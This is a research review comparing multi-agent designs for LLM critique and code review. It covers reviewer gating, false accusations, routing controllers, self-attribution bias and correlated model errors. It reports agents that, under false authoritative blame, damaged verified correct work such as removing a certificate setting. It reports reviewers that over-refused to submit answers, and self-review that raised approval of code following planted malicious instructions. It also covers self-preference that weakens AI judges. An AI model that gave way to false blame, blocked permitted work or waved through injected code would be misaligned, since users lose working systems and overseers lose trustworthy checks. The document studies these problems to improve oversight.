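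One experiment tested whether PER had too little time for review by raising its limit on internal rounds. Final accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.3%, and token use rose from about 400,000 to 557,000 per problem. The share of false warnings that spoiled a right answer also rose, from 8.3% to 18.3%. The extra review gave both correct and false warnings more chances to take effect.

Uptake shouldn't be treated as a measure of quality, because acting on criticism is of limited use if the agents can't produce a better answer. The clearest evidence is a second run, in which the agents used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 835 of the problems. As before, PER's warnings were more precise than Broadcast's (88.1% against 72.2%), and their uptake was far lower (9.2% against 74.2%). But this time PER solved more problems, 65.6% against 58.7%. Broadcast even fell behind the single agent with retries,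 which solved 60.5% with 7 model calls per problem, compared with about 130 for Broadcast.

The best design also depends on what the evaluator costs. The paper defines the cost per solved problem as

K = (T + λV)/A

where T is the average number of tokens, V the average number of evaluator calls, A the share of problems solved, and λ the cost of one evaluator call, measured in tokens. With the averages above, broadcast becomes cheaper than PER when one call costs more than about 209,000 tokens. It becomes cheaper than the single agent with retries at about one million. PER is never the cheapest of the three. Comparing a boxed answer with an answer key costs far less than either threshold, but an hour of an expert's time might not.

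### Changing how criticism reaches the author agent

To narrow down the cause, Yang and colleagues kept PER's model, roles and limits and changed only how the reviewer's advice reached the executor. In one variant, the executor had to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's notes. In the other, the advice appeared in the executor's working context, next to the current answer, instead of only in a separate field.

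| Variant of PER | Solved in the end | Wrong answers left unchanged by review | Uptake | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 48.8% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Forced acknowledgment | 82.5% | 79.2% | 17.5–20.0% | 3.2% |
| Advice in working context | 86.3% | 69.8% | 22.7–24.7% | 4.4% |

Uptake is given as a range because the paper reports two slightly different figures for each variant. Forced acknowledgment worsened every measure. The executor could follow the new instruction by writing the required sentence and still keep its answer unchanged. Similarly, a code-review pipeline that requires a reply to each finding could get replies without changes to the code.

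The result for advice in the working context is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as a sign that more direct delivery improves follow-through, because this variant beat forced acknowledgment. But the two variants differ in two ways, since one adds an acknowledgment and the other moves the advice. Compared with the original PER, which differs only in where the advice appears, uptake and repair both fell, but final accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The researchers suggest that the change may have helped earlier in the process, leaving fewer easily repaired errors for review to catch. That is possible, but the gain would then have come from something other than higher uptake. Neither variant came close to broadcast's uptake, so moving the advice does not reproduce the effect of a shared draft that everyone must approve.

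### Reviewers that withhold submissions

In PER, the reviewer also decides which answers go to the evaluator, and the team learns whether an answer is wrong only if it is sent there. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the reviewer is strict about which answers it sends.

Each team had three agents that worked in sequence for up to six cycles. At the end of each cycle, the third agent could approve the answer and send it to an evaluator that had the correct answer. The evaluator either passed the answer, which ended the run, or failed it and returned a hint. In one version of the team, the agents were a planner, an executor and a reviewer. In the other, all three received the same general instruction to continue the work and state their current best answer. Both versions ran on Omni-MATH with three open models (Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b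 and Llama 3.3 70B) and on SciBench, a set of college science problems, with the first two.

The roles divided the work among the agents. All three agents gave their own answers in at most 12% of first cycles with roles, compared with at least 85% without roles. But the roles did not make the first submitted answer more accurate. Gemma 4 got 80.2% of first answers right on Omni-MATH with or without roles, and gpt-oss-120b did about five percentage points better without them.

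The difference between teams with and without roles appeared in recovery, which the paper defines as the share of problems answered wrong at first that the team eventually gets right. With Gemma 4 on Omni-MATH, the team with roles recovered 22.2% of these problems and the team without roles recovered 60.9%, so removing roles raised final accuracy from 84.6% to 92.1%. The team without roles recovered more in all five combinations of model and benchmark.

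This may be because the team with roles submitted fewer answers and so got less outside feedback. On problems where Gemma 4's first answer was wrong, that team submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. In 84 of 316 such cases, the reviewer never approved anything, so the team got no outside feedback. With Llama 3.3, this happened in 205 of 276 cases. The reviewer's instructions forbade approval immediately after a failure, but that rule accounted for only 19% of the Gemma 4 reviewer's refusals. More than half of its refusals came before the first submission. In later cycles where it was allowed to approve, the reviewer refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the team without roles.

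The researchers then removed the gate, so the team's answer was submitted after every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. They kept the role prompts word for word and ran the experiment once, with Gemma 4 on 400 Omni-MATH problems.

| Gemma 4 team | Verdicts per problem first answered wrongly | Recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, reviewer decides | 1.44 | 18 of 91 (19.8%) | 81.8% |
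| Roles, every answer submitted | 4.20 | 57 of 93 (61.3%) | 91.0% |
| No roles, third agent decides | 3.34 | 45 of 82 (54.9%) | 90.8% |

This is good evidence that the gate held the team back, because the prompts stayed the same and recovery tripled. But the experiment was a single run with one model, and the researchers label it exploratory.

They also tested whether the two teams used each verdict equally well. On problems that both teams had first answered wrongly, they stopped each run of the team without roles once it had received as many verdicts as the team with roles had. Recovery across all five combinations was then only 0.9 percentage points higher for the team with roles (95% interval −1.4 to +3.3).

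That comparison is less informative than its narrow interval suggests. In 507 of the 998 pairs, the team with roles received only one verdict. Cutting the other team off after one failure means it can't recover either, so those pairs always tie. Among the remaining 491, the difference was 1.8 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +6.5. The scoring software also counted a team as wrong when it held a correct answer that it hadn't submitted. Correcting this across all 998 pairs gives the team with roles a lead of 2.9 points, with an interval that excludes zero. These results give no evidence that agents without roles revise better, and those agents seem to have recovered more often mainly because they asked for verdicts more often.

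### When asking more often helps

Submitting an answer for review helps only if the feedback reaches an agent that can use it. In another condition, the agents without roles kept submitting answers but saw neither the verdict nor the hint. Gemma 4's recovery was then 5.1%, compared with 60.9% when all three agents saw the feedback, and the team kept the same answer throughout 84.5% of its failed runs. Deleting the role prompts had also deleted the place where feedback appeared, so comparing this condition only with the team that had roles, which recovered 22.2%, would wrongly suggest that roles help agents repair mistakes. Experimenters who rewrite prompts therefore need to check that each agent still receives the same information.

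The benefit of frequent submission also depends on an evaluator that is almost always right. The evaluator in *Beyond Division of Labor* had the answer key, which it could also see while writing hints. The hints contained the answer verbatim in at most 2.3% of failures, and excluding the affected Gemma 4 runs hardly changed recovery, but the researchers did not check for partial leaks. Each run also stopped as soon as an answer passed, so later revisions could not make it worse.

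Repeated submission would become a risk if the check were less reliable. Suppose a test suite wrongly passes 5% of faulty changes, independently each time. If the author agent submits four different faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. In the payment example, the existing tests passed on the first version because none of them covered a lost reply. Bypassing the reviewer would have ended the loop there and left the double charge in the code. A strict reviewer is more useful when the later check has gaps like this one.

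Forced submission used about 260 more evaluations than the original gate and recovered 39 more problems, which is nearly seven evaluations for each extra recovery. That is worthwhile if an evaluation is a one-minute test run, but perhaps not if it requires a person's attention. Across all five combinations, passes also became less common after the first retry, falling from about a quarter of second verdicts to about a tenth of third and fourth verdicts.

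### When the criticism is wrong

An author agent that readily accepts findings will accept false ones as well. The figures from *Precise but Uncoupled* allow a rough calculation. Let P be the precision of the warnings, g the share of correct warnings that lead to a right answer, and h the share of false warnings that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The net gain per warning is

Pg − (1 − P)h

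For PER this is 0.861 × 0.051 − 0.139 × 0.079, a net gain of 33 right answers per thousand warnings. For broadcast it is 0.644 × 0.286 − 0.356 × 0.292, a net gain of 80 per thousand. Broadcast has the larger net gain, but it makes more than one right answer wrong for every two wrong answers it corrects, compared with one for every four under PER.

If precision fell and the other rates stayed the same, broadcast would do net harm below 51% precision and would do worse than PER below about 48%. Low uptake would then give some protection, but not much, since PER would do net harm below 61%. A better remedy is to screen findings with a verifier or a reviewer-critic pair before they reach the author agent.

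Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested the extreme case, in which the criticism is always false. Their benchmark has 365 tasks in software and office work. Depending on the task, the agent either inherits correct work or first completes and checks the work itself. It is then told, in a message or document, that this work caused a later problem, but not how to fix it. Records in the workspace support the work, but the fact that would disprove the accusation is in an outside system that the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

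In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's approved security certificate for a connection fault and asks the agent to fix it. No replacement certificate exists. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate setting after identifying that this would disable encrypted connections. To measure damage, the benchmark replays ordinary events on the result of the agent's work. In this task it replays 60 connections, which all succeed with the setting and fail without it. In another task, the code divides sums of money into exact cents. The replay makes 17 divisions, so an agent that breaks only the 5 weighted ones causes damage of 5/17.

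The researchers ran 14 recent models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. These six cover the range of results:

| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Agents could damage the work without accepting blame. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work more than twice as often as it accepted blame, and in most of the damaging runs it had already cited the evidence in favour of the existing work. An author agent may therefore correctly explain in the log why a finding is doubtful and still change the code.

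Accusations from someone in authority caused more damage than accusations that applied other kinds of pressure, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that a claim of authority helps an error spread. Averaged over the 14 models, agents resisted with evidence about 7 percentage points less often when they had just finished the work themselves than when they had inherited it. Author agents in review are usually defending work they finished minutes earlier. The coding tool also mattered. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode.

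These results don't estimate how often a false review comment damages code, because the tasks deliberately keep the agent from checking the claim, whereas an author agent can often check it by running the program. The closest match in code review is a finding about something outside the repository, such as how a payment processor handles repeated requests. The accusations also come mostly from colleagues, managers and documents rather than reviewing agents.

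Mao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four coding tools and found that three safeguards reduced the damage the agents did to the work. Without any safeguard, the agents damaged the work in 41.9% of runs.

| Safeguard | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| Instruction to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
| Software that holds destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms | 11.9% |
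| The same hold, applied only when the transcript suggests that the agent is giving in | 10.8% |

The instruction is the simplest of the three and achieved most of the reduction. However, every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score, and the experiment can't show how many true findings the safeguards would also block. A report of the double charge with a failing test attached would satisfy the evidence rule. A true report that relied on the processor's private records might not, and the author agent should then ask for the records rather than dismiss the finding. The researchers leave tests with justified accusations to future work.

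### Learning who should revise and when to stop

All these designs fix in advance who revises the work. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs*, trained a small model to make that decision for each draft. Their controller coordinates three agents of different strength:

1. It reads the problem and picks an agent to write the first draft.
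2. It checks the draft step by step and judges whether it is fully correct.
3. If it accepts the draft, the loop stops.
4. If it rejects the draft, it picks a stronger agent, which receives the problem, the draft and the controller's criticism.
5. The loop also stops after a fixed number of turns, which was three in training.

Having a different agent take over after a rejection avoids some of the uptake problem, because the agent that wrote the rejected draft doesn't have to be persuaded.

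The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The controller earns half a point for choosing an agent that solves the problem and half a point for judging a draft correctly. Each choice also carries a charge c, which discourages overuse of the stronger agents. If an agent solves the problem with probability p, the average reward for choosing it is

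0.5p − c

where c is 0.25 for the strongest agent, 0.125 for the middle one and 0 for the weakest. Looking only at the current turn, the strongest agent is worth choosing over the weakest if its chance of success is more than 50 percentage points higher. For the middle agent, the required advantage over the weakest is 25 points.

Because the rewards add up over turns, the formula gives the controller some incentive to start with a weak agent on a problem that needs a strong one. If the weakest agent solves the problem and the controller accepts the draft, the total is 1.0. If the weakest agent fails and the controller rejects its draft, calls the strongest agent and accepts a correct answer, the total is 1.25.

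The experiments covered seven mathematics benchmarks and two sets of agents. Qwen3 30B was the strongest agent in both sets and could handle at most 25% of calls.

| Method | Average accuracy, first set | Average accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of agent | 56.1% | 50.1% |
| Router-R1, the best competing router | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Critique-and-routing controller | 80.5% | 82.3% |
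| Strongest agent alone, no limit on calls | 85.9% | 85.9% |

The controller beat Router-R1, which in these tests sent each problem to one agent and returned the result unchecked. The controller scored below the strongest agent working alone, so its advantage is that it uses that agent less. The limit applies to the share of calls, not the share of problems, so a controller that makes several calls per problem can use the strongest agent on more than a quarter of the problems. Fang and colleagues report that their controller used it slightly more than Router-R1 did.

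Most of the improvement from repeated review came with the second turn, and further turns added little. But the experiments don't show how much the written criticism contributed. The researchers varied the number of turns and the charges for using agents, and did not test passing the problem to a stronger agent without comments. Some or all of the gain might come from the stronger agent solving the problem itself.

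The controller judged drafts well, but not nearly as accurately as an answer key would. The researchers counted its second-turn decisions on drafts from the two weaker agents.

| Decision on drafts | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts accepted | 271 of 1,163 (23%) | 298 of 1,545 (19%) |
| Right drafts rejected | 216 of 3,021 (7%) | 199 of 2,762 (7%) |

When the controller rejects a correct draft, the pipeline makes another call and the next agent may introduce an error. Accepting a wrong draft ends the loop, so no later agent can fix it. About 9% of the drafts the controller accepted at this stage were wrong in the first set, and about 10% in the second.

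This controller needs the answer key only during training, unlike the gated teams in *Beyond Division of Labor*. A code-review team could train a similar controller on past changes with thorough tests, then use it on changes that lack them. Fang and colleagues designed the reward for tasks where a program can check the answer, however, and the training signal would be weaker for code review because a change can pass every test and still contain the kind of fault the controller is supposed to learn to reject.

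## Experiments on what the reviewer is shown

In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that language models rarely corrected mistakes in their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a test result. *Cross-Context Review*, summarizing that work, notes that attempts at correction sometimes made the answers worse.

The same year, Pan and colleagues had a language model revise essays for a judge built on the same model. The judge's scores could keep rising while human readers saw no improvement, and the size of that gap depended partly on whether the writer and judge shared a context.

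Later experiments have varied the reviewer's input piece by piece, which helps to show what in a shared context does the damage.

### Reviewing in the conversation that produced the work

A reviewer may miss an error because the text is its own. Tsui (2026) gave 14 open models identical errors, presented either as their own output or as text from outside. The models often corrected the error in the outside text but missed it in their own, with an average "blind spot rate" of 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* also summarises these results.

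In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in coding agents. A model wrote a patch for a real software issue and then rated its correctness from 0 to 10, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch arrived in a user's message. In the new conversation, a patch that passed the tests scored higher than a failing one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. Rating in the original conversation raised the scores of bad patches more than those of good ones. In one test, it also made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the project.

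Telling a model "you wrote this" did little by itself to bias its review. The bias came from the code's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written that code. Removing the author's name from a diff is therefore no substitute for a fresh context. A team that tests a self-reviewing agent on stored patches by other authors will tend to overrate the agent, because the bias is weak or absent on those patches. Letting the models think longer did not consistently help.

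The evidence is weaker when the reviewer has to find errors instead of scoring a patch. *Cross-Context Review* planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in four ways.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| A second time, in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
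| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New session, with only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Reviewing in a new session with only the work did better than a second look in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than the first look (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but the author withdrew most of that claim after finding that one run's records could not be verified as model output. The remaining results count against asking an agent to check again in the same session, which produced more false findings and did not improve recall.

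The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. The planted errors came from separate sessions, so the model in the original session was not reviewing mistakes it had just made and justified. That is closer to the situation in which Khullar and colleagues found little bias, so the test may understate how much a fresh context helps an agent catch its real mistakes.

### Adding the author agent's reasoning

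A reviewer in a fresh context has no authorship to defend, but if it receives the author's reasoning as a document, that reasoning might still persuade it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using 500 factual questions answered by the small model Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% right. Judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The paper gives the judges' errors as shares of all answers; the table converts them to shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

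| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

After reading the reasoning, the weak judge approved almost every answer. The stronger judges mostly became more suspicious, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected almost half of the right answers. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning.

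A reviewer that approves almost every answer can also appear to have good judgement when most of the answers are right. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were right, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its agreement with the answer key from 75% to 95%, because it approved 99% of the answers, including most of the wrong ones.

These judges could only read, but a code reviewer can also run the program to test the author's claims. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* studied this case. Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the results through two review tools, giving six combinations of agent and tool. The list of faults to find consisted of 882 comments, which a model had written by comparing each attempt with a hidden reference solution. On pull requests with human reviews, the same procedure recovered 81% of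 what the human reviewers had said.

| What the reviewer received besides the code | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full trajectory | 25.9% |
| The trajectory, to consult only after a first look at the code | 27.1% |
| The trajectory, from which it first picked useful signals | 27.8% |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% |
| A list of questions drawn from the trajectory, each linked to its source | 30.4% |

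The full record helped least, perhaps because reviewers opened only about 10% of its text. Recall fell slightly in the two combinations where GPT-5.6 Sol had also written the code. This is consistent with a shared blind spot, but the drops were only two comments and one comment out of 185.

In one case, the trajectory helped the reviewer find a bug. An agent adding a feature to a Python data-conversion library wrote that its new code would still call developers' custom conversion functions. This claim led the reviewer to register such a function and run the new code, and the code did not call it.

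So showing reviewers the trajectory raised detection. Reviewers who saw the messages filed 1,890 comments and covered 545 reference faults, while those who saw only the code filed 1,945 comments and covered 428, so the improvement did not come from commenting more. It is unknown whether the trajectory also raised trust, since the study had no approve-or-reject decision and did not measure how many comments were wrong.

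The case for a fresh context is therefore that a reviewer should not grade its own last turn and that it can be misled by a fluent account. Only the second argument applies to trajectory review, because the reviewer works in its own session. The judges in Tu and colleagues' experiment were misled this way, but we would have to count the bad code that trajectory reviewers approve to know how often it happens to them.

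### Checked and unchecked evidence

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept each reviewer fixed and changed the evidence it received. Their main set contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests, and 76 of the failures were omissions, which are hard to see in a diff because it shows only what changed. One issue required a database filter to reject anything other than true or false. The agent added a sensible-looking check and a test, but the filter still accepted the number 1 because Python treats it as equal to true.

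Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, approved all nine patches with omissions in the researchers' development set when shown only the patch. The researchers then tried giving reviewers organised notes that listed the changed code, the requirements and possible gaps, all unchecked. In another condition, they showed reviewers the official test results. The table covers 122 further attempts, 90 of them defective.

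| Reviewer | Defects caught, notes → test results | Good patches rejected, notes → test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

Reviewers shown unchecked notes made fewer wrong approvals but more wrong rejections, as did the stronger judges that read an author's reasoning. The notes didn't make reviewers better at telling good work from bad. The size of the model didn't predict the quality of its reviews.

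Reviewers that were shown test outcomes got near-perfect results, but the same tests define which patches count as defective, so the reviewers were in effect given the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore call this condition an upper bound. It does show that a weak reviewer can use decisive evidence. Even so, small models sometimes wrote that a test had failed when the result they were shown was a pass. A clear test result should go straight to a gate rather than through a model that might misread it.

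A working pipeline has no hidden tests, so the researchers built a substitute:

1. Reject a submission that changes no code.
2. Reject a patch that introduces an error a program can detect without running the code.
3. Ask a model to write a test from the issue and the patch, and keep the test only if the old code fails it. Accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
4. Send whatever remains to Llama-3.1-8B, which votes five times and may abstain.

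On 121 attempts, this caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good patches. The last step received 85 of the attempts and caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections.

Approving a patch because it passed a generated test is little better than approving it unchecked. Only 30% of the patches that passed one were correct, about the same as the rate among all patches that changed any code. If the tested patches were typical, a pass was therefore almost no evidence of correctness. A failure was slightly more informative, since 82% of the patches that failed were defective, compared with about 70% of all patches that changed code.

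### More effort or another model

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested reviewers on patches that pass a benchmark's tests but fail a stricter set. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, at three effort settings. The reviewers had the issue text and could run code, but saw nothing the author agent had written about its patch. After the labels were corrected, 55 patches counted as wrong and 35 as correct.

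| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

Higher effort reduced one obvious form of rubber-stamping. At low effort, Opus gave a verdict without any thinking in 18 of its 90 reviews. It approved all 18 patches, including six that were wrong.

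The paper's patch-by-patch counts also allow a rough comparison between raising the reviewer's effort and adding a second model. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches. Raising its effort to high caught one more and added $0.026 per review. Haiku at high effort rejected five wrong patches that Opus at medium had accepted, for $0.008 per review. A gate that required approval from both Opus at medium and Haiku at high would have stopped 34 of the 55, but it would also have rejected between four and six correct patches instead of two. The researchers did not test this gate, and the counts are small.

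The second model added only five rejections because the two mostly caught the same patches. They shared 22 rejections, whereas independent reviewers with the same rejection rates would have shared about 14. The correlation is 0.57, so by the effective-number formula the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent reviewers.

In 111 of the 290 wrong approvals, the reviewer's comments described the defect that the stricter test checks, but the reviewer passed the patch anyway. A pipeline that forwards only the verdict loses those findings. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. A model that coded the issues classified only 6 of the 55 wrong patches as breaking something the issue clearly required, and 32 as not doing so. Without those 32, the study no longer shows a clear benefit from high effort.

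All three reviewers come from one company. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, crossed two companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's Codex tool), on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before → after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
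|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Only the mixed pair with the stronger reviewer gained, so a difference between models does not by itself explain the improvement. That pair still solved slightly fewer problems than Claude working alone. The same model can also be a useful reviewer, since GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures in a fresh context. Routing contributed to the harm in the last row. The prompt required every reviewer to write a final program without first deciding whether the draft needed a change, and Xiang and colleagues observed GPT-5.5 replacing sound solutions with new ones that failed. A reviewer that could only report findings might have done less damage.

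*When Does a Second Model Help?* reached a similar conclusion using the 150 errors that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped create for *Cross-Context Review*. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of these planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (p = 0.006). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 items where every review succeeded, the GPT-5.4 pair found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. The mixed pair that found 85 errors was also among the luckier pairings, since Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29.

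The best reviewer varied with the material. Claude scored higher on code (an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%) and GPT-5.4 on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Outside models also produced a distinct type of false alarm, in which they reported that a tool or feature did not exist, probably because their knowledge didn't include it.

*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* reports a pilot in which Claude and Codex reviewed each other's answers to 20 development tasks. The reviewer raised a problem that mattered in eight cases (40%, 95% interval 19% to 64%). Claude raised such a problem in two of Codex's ten answers, and Codex did so in six of Claude's ten. However, a Claude model did the grading, and the tasks differed between the two directions. The pilot also had no same-provider group, so it doesn't show how many of the eight a fresh session of the model that wrote the answer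 would have found.

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, gives the usual practitioners' advice that if a model must be the judge, it should be a different model from the one that produced the work. The experiments give stronger support for giving the reviewer a different context than for using a different model. When a different model helped, it was usually also a better reviewer.

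### How often models make the same mistake

Larger comparisons suggest that overlap like that between Opus and Haiku also occurs between models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the overlap may grow as reviewers improve.

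A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more agreement. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group has knowledge a vote can't extract. That figure overstates what the group knows, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option by luck.

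Goel and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a judge is a weaker check when its mistakes resemble the author's, and that judges tend to favour models that resemble them.

Like other results from fixed-answer questions, these rates don't transfer directly to code review. The closest measurement is the overlap between findings in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Two Claude sessions both found, on average, 52% of the planted errors that at least one of them found. The figure was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and a smaller Google model. Changing the model diversified the findings only modestly, and a weak reviewer overlaps less partly because it finds fewer errors.

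### Self-preference

Similar errors and favouritism are both reasons to doubt a model's judgement of its own work. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) offered a simpler explanation, which is that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, including their own.

The bias is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which counts a preference as bias only if a judge favours its own bad answer more often than an equally bad answer from a comparable model. This avoids labelling a judge as biased when it simply can't tell good answers from bad ones on hard questions. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that extends the concern to whole families of models,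 so replacing a model with another from the same family may not remove the bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken the effect. The bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see which model had written each answer, so anonymity did not offer much protection either. This agrees with Khullar and colleagues' finding that explicit statements of authorship matter little, and Delphi-style anonymity still leaves a model's own style visible.

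Finding bugs is a different task from ranking finished answers, and self-preference need not prevent it, since GPT-5.5 repaired bugs in its own drafts. The bias matters most when a reviewer or aggregator chooses between versions and its own model wrote one of them.

### Independence or intent

Hiding the author agent's account protects the reviewer's independence, but it can also keep the reviewer from knowing what the code is for. Experimental results differ on how much this harms the review.

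In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, withholding the original request from the reviewer did no measurable harm. F1 fell slightly for GPT-5.4 (32.3% to 32.1%) and rose by two or three points for two Google models, though the paper did not test these differences for significance. Claude in a new session also scored higher without the request, by 4.8 points (p = 0.057). Many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts or contradictions, were visible in the work itself. The omissions that Guo and colleagues collected are different, because a reviewer who doesn't know that the filter should reject the number 1 has no reason to object when it doesn't.

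*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* suggests the opposite, but its reviewers without a trajectory had no task description either. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what the user wanted, and possibly none from the agent's reasoning. Separating the two would take an experiment that none of these studies ran, with three groups of reviewers: one with only the diff, one with the diff and the request, and one with the diff, the request and the agent's messages. It would have to count bad patches approved as well as faults found.

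Some evidence supports two compromises. One is to have the reviewer form a view of the code before reading the author's account. Reviewers found fewer faults this way than when they had the messages from the start (27.1% against 29.0%), but the delay is meant to prevent wrong approvals, which the study did not count. The other is to use two reviewers. Across the six combinations, reviewers with the list of questions matched 574 of 1,764 reference faults, and those with only the code matched 140 that the first group had missed. Together they matched 40% of the faults, compared with 33% for the first group alone. However, any second review would have matched some further faults, and the study doesn't compare this pair with two informed reviewers.

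The list of questions also suggests a way to convey intent without the author agent's assurances. In the payment example, the pipeline could send the reviewer the user's request and ask whether the processor rejects duplicate charges, rather than pass on the author agent's assumption that it does. The reviewer would then know what to test without being given a claim to agree with.

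## Benchmark comparisons of whole code-review designs

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a pipeline to see the effect. A team setting up code review has to pick a complete design, and several studies compare complete designs on the same benchmark. The ranking can depend on the benchmark's definition of success.

LiveCodeBench sets programming-contest problems, and a program succeeds if it passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and checks each patch with hidden tests. Both score the final code, so a good review raises the score only if the author agent acts on it correctly. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) scores the review itself. A model comments on a real pull request, and a second model judges whether its comments raise the same issues as the human reviewers' original comments.

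### Blind reviewers and a meta-reviewer

Wang and colleagues designed MARS to use fewer resources than debate. Its reviewers don't see one another's reviews and report to a meta-reviewer. When n agents all read one another's messages in a debate, each round involves n(n − 1) deliveries, whereas n MARS reviewers send only n reports. For n = 10, that is 90 deliveries compared with 10.

The researchers tested MARS on exam questions, using older models. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

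| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with written reasoning | 43.3% | 677 |
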